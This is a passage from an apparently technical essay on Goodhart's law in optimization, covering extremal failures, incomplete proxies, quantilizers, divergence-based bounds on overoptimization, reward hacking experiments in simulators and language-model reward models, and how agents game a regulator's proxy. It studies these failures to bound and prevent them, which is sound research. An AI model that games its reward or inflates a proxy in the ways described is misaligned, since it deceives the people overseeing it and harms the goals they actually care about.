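Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, one relation holds everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version that is accurate only near the cases they studied, such as a straight line fitted to a slight curve. In the second, a change of regime, the relation itself differs beyond some point, so even perfect knowledge of the ordinary range doesn't help. For example, an instrument that measures wind speed may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, and the relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere.

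Suppose someone has tested proxy values from 0 to 1 and found that the goal roughly equals the proxy. The table shows three goals that fit this finding.

| Goal | At u = 1 | At u = 5 | At u = 10 | At u = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = u | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| V = min(u, 5) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| V = u − 0.1u² | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0 | −900 |

The second goal follows a different rule from 5 onward, and the third is a curve that looks almost straight at first. Between 0 and 1, the three differ by at most 0.1. The first two are identical there, so no amount of testing in that range could tell them apart. If each test measures the goal with an error of standard deviation 1, distinguishing the third from the first with reasonable confidence would take about 2,000 tests spread across the range. A single test at u = 10 would probably separate all three.

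At u = 100 the proxy overestimates the second goal by 95, but there is no regret because the goal is at its maximum of 5, well above the roughly 0.5 that an average option in the tested range would give. At the same proxy value, the harm under the third goal is about 900. The two goals differ only in their slope beyond the tested range. If a goal levels off, the earlier gain remains even as the overestimate grows, but if it slopes downward, the harm keeps growing until the goal reaches its lowest possible value or the proxy can't rise any further.

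So we can't tell how large the loss is from knowing that a failure is extremal, or from knowing which of the two forms it takes. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for a change of regime, the goal is U + x up to some threshold and U + y above it. The loss can be quite small. If x and y are constants and y is 3 lower than x, crossing the threshold lowers the goal by 3 units once, and raising the proxy by another 3 makes up for it.

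Someone who takes all three goals seriously can allow for the danger. If they judge the goals equally likely, the expected goal value peaks at 5 when u = 10 and is −265 at u = 100. But the best choice of u depends heavily on the probabilities. If they give the third goal only a 1% chance and split the rest between the other two, they would choose a proxy value of about 250, and the result would be about −6,100 if the third goal were the true one. Demski and Garrabrant accept that Bayesian reasoning solves the problem in principle, but they doubt that a prior can anticipate what is wrong with proposals that an optimizer has selected for scoring well under that same prior. They find extremal Goodhart especially worrying because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

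### When the boundary decides what is chosen

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example in which stronger selection alone causes the failure, without any change in the options. The proxy and the goal are correlated and normally distributed, but options too far from the centre are impossible. At first, drawing more candidates and keeping the one with the highest proxy value finds better and better options. Eventually the limit on possible options determines the choice, and the correlation no longer matters.

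For example, suppose U and V each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and we then remove every option for which U² + V² exceeds 16. This removes only about 0.3% of the options.

| Proxy value | Options that score higher | Average goal value at this score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 1.60 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 200 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,100 | 2.07 |
| 3.5 | 1 in 200,000 | 1.67 |
| 3.75 | 1 in 18 million | 1.21 |
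| 4 | none | 0 |

Without the cut, the average goal value at a score of 4 would be 3.2. With it, the only option that scores 4 has a goal value of 0, because any other goal value would put it outside the circle. Someone who tested a few hundred candidates would see the goal value rise steadily with the proxy and have little reason to expect a decline.

In this example, extreme selection cancels the gain but does no harm, since a random pick is also worth 0 on average. This is true only because the boundary is a circle centered on the average option. Suppose instead that an option is possible if U² + UV + V² is at most 27. This removes even fewer options, about 0.2%, but the highest possible proxy value is 6, and the option with that value is worth −3.

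Random sampling would practically never find that option, since fewer than one draw in 10^40 would land near it. An optimizer that constructs its options instead of sampling them at random could reach it directly. The number of random draws needed to reach a bad option is therefore a poor guide to how safe a more direct search would be. Garrabrant's general remedy is to choose an option whose proxy value is high, but not so high that the option is far from familiar cases.

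### A proxy that leaves something out

In the examples so far, the goal turns downward simply because of the formula or the boundary. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that this might happen in practice because the things people care about compete for resources.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy includes only some of the attributes that the goal depends on. More of each attribute is better, but a constraint limits which states are possible, and raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. They first prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

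Their main theorem, that such a proxy can cause an arbitrarily large loss, depends on a condition about preferences and resources. For every goal value v, however low, the set of states that the constraint allows and that are worth at least v must be compact. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead either to a forbidden state or to one worth less than v.

Because the set is compact, some state in it has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimizer can again lower an omitted attribute and raise a mentioned one, which gives a higher score than any state in the set has. An optimizer that maximizes the proxy must therefore leave the set and end up with a goal value below v. The proof holds for any v, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

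For a case with two attributes, suppose a video platform divides its resources between watch time, x, and its users' well-being, y, and that x + y can be at most 4. The goal is

V = (1 − 2^−x) + (1 − 2^−y).

Each extra unit of an attribute adds half as much value as the one before, and each unit lost removes twice as much as the last. The proxy is watch time alone.

| Watch time (x) | Well-being (y) | Goal value |
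|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.0 |
| 10 | −6 | −62 |
| 14 | −10 | −1,022 |

If a platform starts with 1 unit of watch time and 3 of well-being, increasing watch time does some good at first. Losses begin after x = 2 and soon double with each further unit. The proxy is therefore good evidence of improvement near the start but very poor evidence later, even though the formula for the goal stays the same.

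### Does the omitted attribute have a floor?

The size of the loss depends mostly on how far an omitted attribute can fall. If well-being can't go below 0 in the example, the platform ends with a goal value of 0.94, only 0.44 less than it started with. If well-being can fall to −10, the goal value ends at −1,022. Neth made the same point with the happiness and beauty example.

The paper's illustration has a floor of this kind. A recommendation system affects four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The goal is their sum, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy is revenue plus engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, and the system trades the second pair for the first, keeping the values within each pair equal. As the proxy rises from 2 to 10, the goal rises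 from 16 to its maximum of 20. By the time the proxy reaches 14, the goal is back at 16, and raising the proxy by the last possible 0.14 lowers the goal by almost 2 more.

But the goal stops falling at about 14.1. The square of diversity is smallest at zero, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this example as an instance of their main theorem, but even a platform that started from the best state would lose less than 6 points.

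Most things people care about probably have a lower limit, since nobody can lose more health or freedom than they have, but they can still lose all of it.

### Do returns have to diminish?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a set of assumptions that guarantees compactness. The main one is that as each attribute increases, its importance relative to the resources it uses falls, eventually to nothing.

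Neth describes a case without diminishing returns. The goal is x + 2y, the constraint is that x + y is at most 5, and the proxy is y. Moving a unit of resources from x to y always loses 1 and gains 2, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes the goal, no matter how far x falls. If the proxy were x, each unit moved from y to x would lower the goal by 1, and without a floor on y the loss would have no limit. The theorem's condition therefore makes *every* incomplete proxy fail. Without it, some incomplete proxies are safe and others are disastrous, depending on whether they include the more valuable attributes.

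Slightly diminishing returns may not be enough to cause failure. If an extra unit of x always adds at least 2 to the total value, and losing a unit of y never subtracts more than 1, then trading a unit of y for a unit of x always increases the total. The danger comes from attributes that become much more important as they run out, as food, sleep and clean air plausibly do.

Neth also considers compactness too strict, because it rules out any goal with a lowest possible value. If the platform's goal cannot fall below −10, the theorem no longer applies, but maximizing watch time still drives the goal down to −10.

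Neth prefers a condition called Balance, which requires that the omitted attributes are not all at their minimum in the best possible states. Maximizing the proxy drives them all to their minimum, so it can't lead to one of the best states. Balance applies more widely, but it establishes only that there will be regret. Whether there is also harm depends on the starting state.

### Other assumptions in the theorem

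Another assumption of the model is that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the proxy. A reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper complained that the result depends heavily on assumptions of this kind, and that the main theorem amounts to little more than the claim that unlimited movement causes unlimited loss unless there is some way to move without loss.

The assumption often fails in practice. A school that cares only about marks might cut its pupils' sleep from nine hours to eight to make time for revision, but cutting it from five hours to four would probably lower their marks. The school would therefore stop cutting sleep once further cuts no longer raised marks. An attribute omitted from the proxy has some protection as long as the proxy depends on it, but a more capable optimizer might remove that protection by finding a way to raise the proxy without that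 attribute.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that the model excludes improvements that benefit everyone. This is partly unfair, because a state below the limit set by the constraint can improve in every attribute at once. But the constraint is fixed, so the model does exclude new methods that would raise that limit. Adding them wouldn't solve the platform's problem, since an optimizer that maximizes only watch time would use any new resources for watch time too.

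Adding the missing attributes to the proxy doesn't necessarily help either. Cross and colleagues study a similar model and give a condition under which a proxy can be catastrophic even though it depends on every attribute. On the platform, for example, if the proxy is x + 0.001y, moving a unit from well-being to watch time still raises the proxy by 0.999, so well-being falls as before. Even if the proxy uses the correct formula for well-being, 1 − 2^−y, but gives it only a thousandth of the weight of x, the optimizer stops at y ≈ −10.5, where the goal is about −1,440. The loss is then bounded but unacceptably large. Marklund and colleagues reach a related conclusion about proxies that contain too little information about the goal.

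Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to require the optimizer to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in the goal. But a platform that already uses all its resources could do nothing useful under this rule. Another reviewer pointed out that keeping an attribute fixed can itself be harmful. If the height of a growing tree were an omitted attribute, the system would have to keep cutting the tree.

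The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it always includes the attributes people currently care about most. On the platform, this would mean no longer rewarding watch time once x reached 2. But as the same reviewer noted, this seems to require knowing how much each attribute currently matters, and someone who knew that could put it directly into the proxy.

### How this differs from heavy-tailed noise

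At the end of the truncated example, the goal value is back at its average. Heavy-tailed error that is independent of the goal produces the same result, so we can't identify the mechanism from the outcome alone. But with independent error, selection can't push the average goal value below that of a random pick. In the truncated example, the error depends on the goal, since an option with a proxy value of 4 can only have a goal value of 0. With a different boundary or goal, the result could be much worse than a random pick.

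In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one of its writers says they assumed independence to study regressional Goodhart, though this writer considers extremal Goodhart more important overall. Another commenter finds independence implausible. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they would not in a world with more lifelike dummies than people.

The disagreement is partly about what makes a failure extremal. One definition is that it happens outside the tested range, as when Gao and colleagues use the term for reward models that fail on unfamiliar kinds of answers. Another is that the error depends on the goal. The two definitions often agree, but not always. In the earlier example with good and bad candidates, the bad ones had larger errors, so the error depended on the goal. But a scout who had seen a million candidates would know that very high scores are a bad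 sign, and the failure would be within the tested range. Conversely, the rare scoring glitch was independent of the goal but would have surprised anyone who had checked only 100 scores.

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang is hard to classify on either view. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward what they have already seen. The proxy is a simulated user whose tastes drift too slowly. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the proxy had 61,099 points of satisfaction there but only 986 on the goal, while the best setting had 56,539 on the goal.

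The winning setting had an extreme score, but its value, 0.19, was ordinary and not far from the best one, 0.31. El-Mhamdi and Hoang connect the failure with a heavy-tailed error, though it also fits Manheim and Garrabrant's description of a model that is too simple.

Selection can do harm only if the proxy's error depends on the goal, and testing the relevant range affects only whether people see that harm coming. When the error can depend on the goal, even a very broad test guarantees little. The railway agent disagreed with people about only one state in four, and Cross and colleagues prove that one such disagreement can be enough for catastrophe among any finite number of states, provided people consider none of them perfect. If people do consider some states perfect, a catastrophe also requires the system to undervalue every one of them.

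## How distance from the tested distribution limits the loss

Even a broad test can miss an outcome that the proxy badly overrates. But if the outcome is rare under the reference policy, a model that stays close to that policy will seldom reach it. Several theorems use this idea to bound the loss. They differ in how they measure distance and how much they assume about the error.

### Capping how much more likely an outcome can become

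As before, p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of an outcome y before and after optimization. The limit that assumes least about the error caps q(y)/p(y) at n for every outcome. Best-of-n always stays within this limit because it can select y only if at least one of the n draws produced it, which has probability at most n·p(y). At n = 1,000, it therefore selects a one-in-a-million outcome at most one time in a thousand, even if the proxy scores that outcome highest.

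The same limit applies to averages, so optimization can multiply the average of a quantity that is never negative by at most n. The part of the error X above zero is such a quantity, so the average overestimate after optimization is at most n times the average positive error under the reference policy. This bound holds even if the errors have a heavy tail, depend on the goal or come from an unnoticed flaw, as long as their average is finite.

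This generality makes the bound very loose. A standard normal error has an average positive part of about 0.4, so the bound at n = 1,000 is about 400. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages only 3.24.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an optimizer called a quantilizer, which limits how much more likely any action can become. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the design. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one, ranks the actions by expected score, and picks at random from the top share s. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution, and the expected cost is at most ten times as high. In general, the expected cost grows by a factor of at most 1/s.

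Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same protection gets a higher score. If a strategy must keep the expected cost within ten times the base cost, whatever the costs turn out to be, it can't make any action more than ten times as likely, because all the cost might come from that one action. The highest-scoring strategy under this cap raises the best actions to ten times their base probability and drops the rest, which is what a 0.1-quantilizer does. Best-of-10 has the same cap but reaches it only for the very best actions. If the scores are normally distributed, best-of-10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the 0.1-quantilizer averages 1.75.

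To see how selective a quantilizer should be, suppose the proxy is standard normal under the base distribution and the average positive error is 0.05.

| Actions it picks from | Average proxy value | Largest possible overestimate | Guaranteed goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
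| Top 5% | 2.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

The guarantee is best at about the top 10%. Beyond that, the possible overestimate grows faster than the proxy value. The actual result could be much better than the guarantee, which covers the case where all the overrated actions are at the very top.

### Errors with a finite variance

A tighter bound is available if the error has a finite standard deviation σ under the reference policy. It uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of (q(y)/p(y) − 1)² under the reference policy. The change in the average error is the average, again under the reference policy, of

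(q(y)/p(y) − 1) · (X − average X).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of its factors' root-mean-squares, which here are √χ² and σ. Optimization can therefore raise the average error by at most σ√χ². For best-of-n, χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), so the bound grows roughly as √(n/2) instead of n.

### Errors with thin tails

KL limits require the stronger assumption that the error X is sub-Gaussian. If X averages zero under the reference policy, this means that the average of e^(tX) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every t, so the tails of X are no thicker than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

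For the proof, multiply each outcome's reference probability by e^(tX), for some positive t, and rescale. The KL divergence of the optimized policy from this new distribution can't be negative. Written out, this says that

t · (average X after optimization) ≤ KL + log(average e^(tX) before optimization) ≤ KL + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2KL)/σ gives the tightest bound, σ√(2KL). At a KL divergence of 8 nats, the average error can rise by at most 4σ.

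The table applies the three bounds to best-of-n with a standard normal error. The last row shows the overestimate in the worst case, where the proxy consists only of error.

| | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-ratio bound | 4.0 | 40 | 399 |
| Chi-squared bound | 2.1 | 7.0 | 22 |
| KL bound | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Worst case | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The KL bound is close to the worst case, but it depends on the assumption about tails. A policy 8 nats from the reference can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to 63%. Best-of-n at the same distance, with about 8,100 candidates, can raise it only to 0.8%. This matters less if the error is sub-Gaussian, because a one-in-a-million error then can't exceed about 5σ. If the error is heavy-tailed, an error that rare could be enormous, which is why KL limits fail in that case.

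Zhang and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, which puts all three limits on one scale. Its order, α, determines how heavily it penalizes large increases in probability:

D_α = log(average of (q(y)/p(y))^(α−1) under the optimized policy) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α grows without limit. Capping a higher-order divergence can bound the average error for heavier tails. By Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, a cap on the divergence of order α bounds the average error if the average of |X|^(α/(α−1)) is finite. Order 2 therefore requires a finite variance. The required power grows without limit as α approaches 1, and for the KL divergence itself, even finite averages of every power aren't enough.

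In the power-law example from the discussion of heavy tails, a policy that gives a million-point answer once in 100,000 tries has a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats from its reference, but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

Zhang and colleagues prove bounds for errors whose chance of exceeding t falls at least as fast as e^(−(t/K)^θ), up to a constant factor. The tail is heavy when θ is below 1. For these bounds, the reward under best-of-n grows at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ). With θ = 1/2, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises this factor, (log n)², from 21 to 48. For normal tails the factor is √(log n), which rises from 2.1 to 2.6.

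### When the proxy correlates with the goal

The bounds so far limit how much the proxy can overestimate, but a developer also wants to know whether the goal improved. Laidlaw and colleagues answer this using ρ, the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Their definition of reward hacking requires ρ to be positive, but the two rewards can differ by any amount in states that the base policy never reaches. They argue that this definition matches how people design proxies, by imagining typical behaviour and choosing a reward that works for it.

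If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, their guarantee is

goal gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

The proof uses the chi-squared argument again. It standardizes both rewards and subtracts ρ times the goal from the proxy. The remainder has a variance of 1 − ρ², so its average can rise by at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²). If the proxy's average rises by more than this, the goal's average must have risen too.

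With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the remainder can raise the proxy by at most 0.6. If the proxy rose by 0.9, the goal rose by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. The proxy can rise by at most 1 at this distance, so the bound guarantees a rise in the goal only for policies that get more than 60% of the largest possible proxy gain. With ρ = 0.3, they would need more than 95%.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case. Any standardized goal with correlation ρ is ρ times the standardized proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times a part that doesn't correlate with the proxy. A policy with a proxy gain of a uses up a² of its chi-squared divergence on that gain. Only the remaining χ² − a² can push the other part down, so the worst possible goal gain is

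ρ·a − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − a²).

In the example, this is 0.46 instead of 0.38. However, both formulas become positive at the same proxy gain, so the sharper one guarantees larger improvements but doesn't show that any additional policies are safe.

### Five simulated tests

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their theory in the traffic simulator described earlier and in four other settings:

- In a simulated pandemic, a policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
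- In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a policy gives insulin. The goal is the patient's health, but the proxy favours spending less on insulin.
- A language model learns from a small reward model, while a larger and more robust one serves as the goal.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

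In all five cases, the proxy correlated with the goal under the base policy, but unrestricted training on the proxy produced a policy that did worse on the goal than the base policy.

They then penalized the trained policy's distance from the base policy, using either KL or chi-squared divergence. Some penalties compared the actions the two policies take in each state. Others compared their occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches each state or state-action pair. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs at each method's best penalty strength. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

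| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
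| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In the median run, every kind of penalty prevented the large losses. The clearest difference was between penalties on actions and penalties on occupancy. In the glucose simulator, the action penalties left patients slightly worse off than the base policy did, while the best occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the gain from training on the true reward. The advantage of chi-squared over KL is less consistent. In the language-model test it was 0.13 points, while the KL runs varied by 0.27. The medians also don't show some failures. The traffic runs with the KL penalty on states had a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand, so at least one must have gone badly wrong.

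Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the most true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody can do this when the true reward is unknown, so they instead chose the assumed correlation that gave the best worst-case result. Their method had better worst-case rewards than the original method. They also tested policies on 1,000 randomly drawn goals at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulators, where their method had a higher average reward and less variation over a wide range of correlations.

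### The geometry of overoptimization

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that the proxy and the goal point in roughly the same direction. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure. The possible policies form a solid with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. A policy's total reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

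Suppose training starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. If the angle between goal and proxy is less than 90°, the goal also rises at first. When the path reaches a side, it turns to follow that side, because that is the only way to raise the proxy further. This new direction may lower the goal.

For example, suppose the proxy direction in two dimensions is (1, 0), and the path reaches a side along which it can only move in the direction (0.6, −0.8). Each unit of movement then adds 0.6 to the proxy. If the goal direction is 60° above the proxy direction, at (0.5, 0.87), each unit lowers the goal by about 0.39. If it is only 30° above, at (0.87, 0.5), each unit raises the goal by about 0.12.

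Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop training. Suppose the developer believes that the angle between goal and proxy is at most θ, and the path currently makes an angle φ with the proxy. The worst possible goal then makes an angle of θ + φ with the path. It starts to fall when θ + φ exceeds 90°, or equivalently when the proxy gain per unit of distance, cos φ, is less than sin θ. In the example the proxy gain is 0.6, so the rule stops training at the side if θ = 60° (sin θ = 0.87) and continues if θ = 30° (sin θ = 0.5).

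Stopping can forgo gains because the goal may not be the worst possible one. If the goal were 60° *below* the proxy, continuing along the side would raise it by 0.99 per unit.

The researchers tested this in small simulated environments, including grids, random worlds and trees. They built the proxies by mixing the true reward with an unrelated random one in different proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as training continued. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. It also counts any fall from the peak, even if the final policy is still better than the starting one. The stopping rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

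The rule requires more knowledge than Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee does. The guarantee uses a correlation that a developer can estimate from the base policy's behaviour, but the rule uses an angle that depends on the goal in every reachable state, including untested ones. If the true angle is larger than assumed, stopping early may do no better than full optimization. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but accurate check, such as expert judgement. That could work if the experts also judge unfamiliar behaviour.

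### How safe is the reference policy?

All the bounds that compare probabilities are relative to the reference policy. If that policy often causes disasters, staying close to it provides little protection. In the railway example, both trains turned and crashed in one of four equally likely states, so an optimizer could make the crash certain without making any outcome more than four times as likely.

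MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Suppose half the base policy's actions gain 100 and half lose 100. The base policy breaks even on average, but a quantilizer with a bad proxy could pick only from the losing half.

An agent that seeks only a good enough result might still build a maximizer to get it. A quantilizer will rarely do this if building one is very unlikely under the base distribution.

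Developers can study the reference policy before they optimize anything. Making a failure ten times rarer in that policy also lowers the cap on its probability after optimization by a factor of ten. Developers don't need to know which failures the proxy overrates, because the cap covers all of them. Laidlaw and colleagues add that if the reference policy is nearly optimal, a policy that meets their guarantee will be too.

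Showing that a disaster is rare takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million tries, testers need about three million tries without seeing it. Best-of-1,000 sampling would then choose that failure less than one time in a thousand, which may still be too often if the failure is deadly.

### Outcomes and actions

Limiting each action separately can still allow a large change in the outcome. Suppose an AI agent enters a six-digit code one digit at a time, and its base distribution makes all ten digits equally likely. If it applies a 0.1-quantilizer to each digit, it picks the highest-scoring digit every time, so it always enters the same code, which the base distribution would produce once in a million tries. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranked whole codes would enter that code at most once in 100,000 tries. MIRI mentions repeated games as a known weakness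 of ordinary quantilizers.

Penalties that average over steps have a similar problem. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance each day of making an irreversible mistake, and training raises this to 0.2%. The KL divergence between the policy's daily choices before and after training is only about 0.0004 nats, but the chance of making the mistake within 1,000 days rises from 63% to 86%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty based on the average difference between action probabilities can rule out harm in every environment. In their glucose simulator, slightly smaller insulin doses moved typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

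The remedy is to limit distance over whole outcomes. For a task of known length, one can also limit the sum of the expected KL divergence over all steps, because the outcomes of two policies can't differ by more than the full sequences of events that produced them. Laidlaw and colleagues show that action and occupancy penalties are equivalent for a language model that gives a single answer to a prompt. They expect the two to differ when models hold longer conversations or use tools.

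Occupancy is harder to measure than action probabilities. Laidlaw's and Liu's groups both train a second network to estimate how much more often the new policy reaches each state than the base policy does. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained this network too little, so the new policy still reached states that the base policy never visited. More training reduced the problem. They detected no such states in the pandemic and glucose simulators, but they caution that the network may fail to recognise rare events. Their worst-case scores also exclude runs that entered unvisited states, where the true reward could be arbitrarily low, so those scores need to be read alongside how often a policy entered such states.

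### The same limits restrict the gain

A cap on probability ratios also limits good outcomes. If one in a billion of the reference policy's answers solves a hard problem, best-of-1,000 solves it at most one time in a million. If the reference policy never solves it, no policy with a finite probability ratio to the reference can solve it either.

Insisting on a guarantee can mean giving up much of the gain even from ordinary improvements. For a normally distributed proxy with a correlation of 0.8 to the goal, the guaranteed goal gain from best-of-n under Liu and colleagues' formula peaks at about 0.54 standard deviations with five candidates and becomes negative beyond 21. If the goal is jointly normal with the proxy, the average gain is 0.93 with five candidates and 2.0 with a hundred. Someone who stops at five because of the guarantee would miss more than half of the gain available from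 a hundred. In the pandemic simulator, the best penalty achieved only 21% of the gain from training on the true reward.

Stronger assumptions can reduce this drawback. The second version of Liu and colleagues' method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many implausible goals that the first version has to account for. The second version had the best worst-case results when the assumption was right but lost its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training. Taylor suggests another approach, in which a quantilizer has to keep its impact low only in a specified domain.

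Better preference data may justify a larger KL budget. Developers can also optimize in stages, testing each new policy before using it as the next reference. Stages allow much larger total gains, but the caps on how much more likely an outcome can become multiply across rounds. After three rounds of best-of-10, an outcome may be up to 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start, the same limit as for one round of best-of-1,000. Stages are safer only because of the tests between rounds, which give developers a chance to find a failure while it is at most ten times as common as in the last policy they tested.

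## Optimizing against an agent with other aims

Adversarial Goodhart is the mechanism that involves a second agent with its own goal, W. Limits on distance from a reference policy give little protection if that agent can tamper with the policy. If the agent arranges for 1% of the policy's answers to be bad ones with the highest possible score, best-of-100 sampling picks a bad one 63% of the time.

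### How an agent games a regulator

Manheim and Garrabrant call whoever chooses by the proxy the regulator. In the subcase they name after Campbell's law, the agent has its own aims from the start and selects before the regulator does. The regulator's proxy is U = V + X as usual, and the agent selects options with a high value of

A = W · X.

Suppose a headhunter draws up a shortlist for a basketball scout, who will pick the tallest players on it. W is the fee each player would pay the headhunter, relative to the average. A is high when W and X are both well above zero or both well below it, so the headhunter lists players who would pay high fees and are tall for their skill, along with players who would pay low fees and are short for their skill. The listed players would pay no more on average than anyone else, so the list looks unbiased. But the scout picks the tallest, and nearly all of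 them would pay high fees.

The overestimate grows because the headhunter has favoured large errors, but the scout doesn't necessarily end up with worse players, since W and V are unrelated in this formula. The team would lose skill as well only if the players who pay well were worse, perhaps because good players don't need a headhunter.

A regulator can also create an adversary by rewarding high proxy values. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call a normal cobra effect, the agent raises the proxy by changing a cause of it that the regulator ignored. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where the British supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

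The story is probably false. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces it to an 1873 newspaper report on a bounty in Madras, which described the breeding only as a doubtful allegation. In 1887 the Bombay Natural History Society told the government that such breeding was "highly improbable", and Friends of Snakes found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. The group campaigns for snake conservation, and a lack of records doesn't prove that nobody bred cobras. But Joseph Fayrer, a colonial medical official who supported the bounties, also thought that breeding venomous snakes would never be profitable. Hanoi in 1902 is a better example. The French colonial government paid for rats' tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go.

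In a non-causal cobra effect, the rewarded agent only selects among existing options. Suppose a college pays a recruiter according to the test scores of the applicants they find. The recruiter doesn't change anyone's score, but searches through 1,000 people instead of the ten the college would have seen. As in the earlier best-of-n example, the wider search raises both the top applicant's ability and the amount by which the score overstates it. The college gains from this unless it overpays for the score, or the search reaches scores so high that the test no longer tracks ability.

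In all these cases, the agent causes harm through one of the other three mechanisms. A player can measure his height many times and submit the highest reading, which exploits noise (regressional), or he can wear thick shoes (causal). A sports agent who knows that scouts overrate extreme height can look for someone with a pituitary disorder (extremal). An adversary, unlike bad luck, chooses whichever mechanism works best against the regulator.

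Some of the earlier guarantees fail when an agent has other aims. Independent noise does no harm on average, but an agent can make the noise depend on quality. Suppose each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and a good player is two units better than a poor one. If the good player submits one reading and the poor player submits the best of 1,000, the poor player's error averages 3.24, so he scores about 1.2 units higher on average.

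Besides attacking the proxy's value, an agent can feed another system false inputs or take over its goal directly (Manheim, 2018, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*).

### A small model of gaming

Suppose an agent gains 1 for each unit by which it inflates the proxy, and pays kg²/2 for g units of gaming. Its net gain is g − kg²/2. Each further unit costs more than the last, and the agent stops when the next one would cost as much as it brings in, at

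g = 1/k.

If each unit of gaming lowers the regulator's goal V by 0.2, the regulator loses 0.2/k.

| Cost k | Gaming g | Agent's spending | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 20 |

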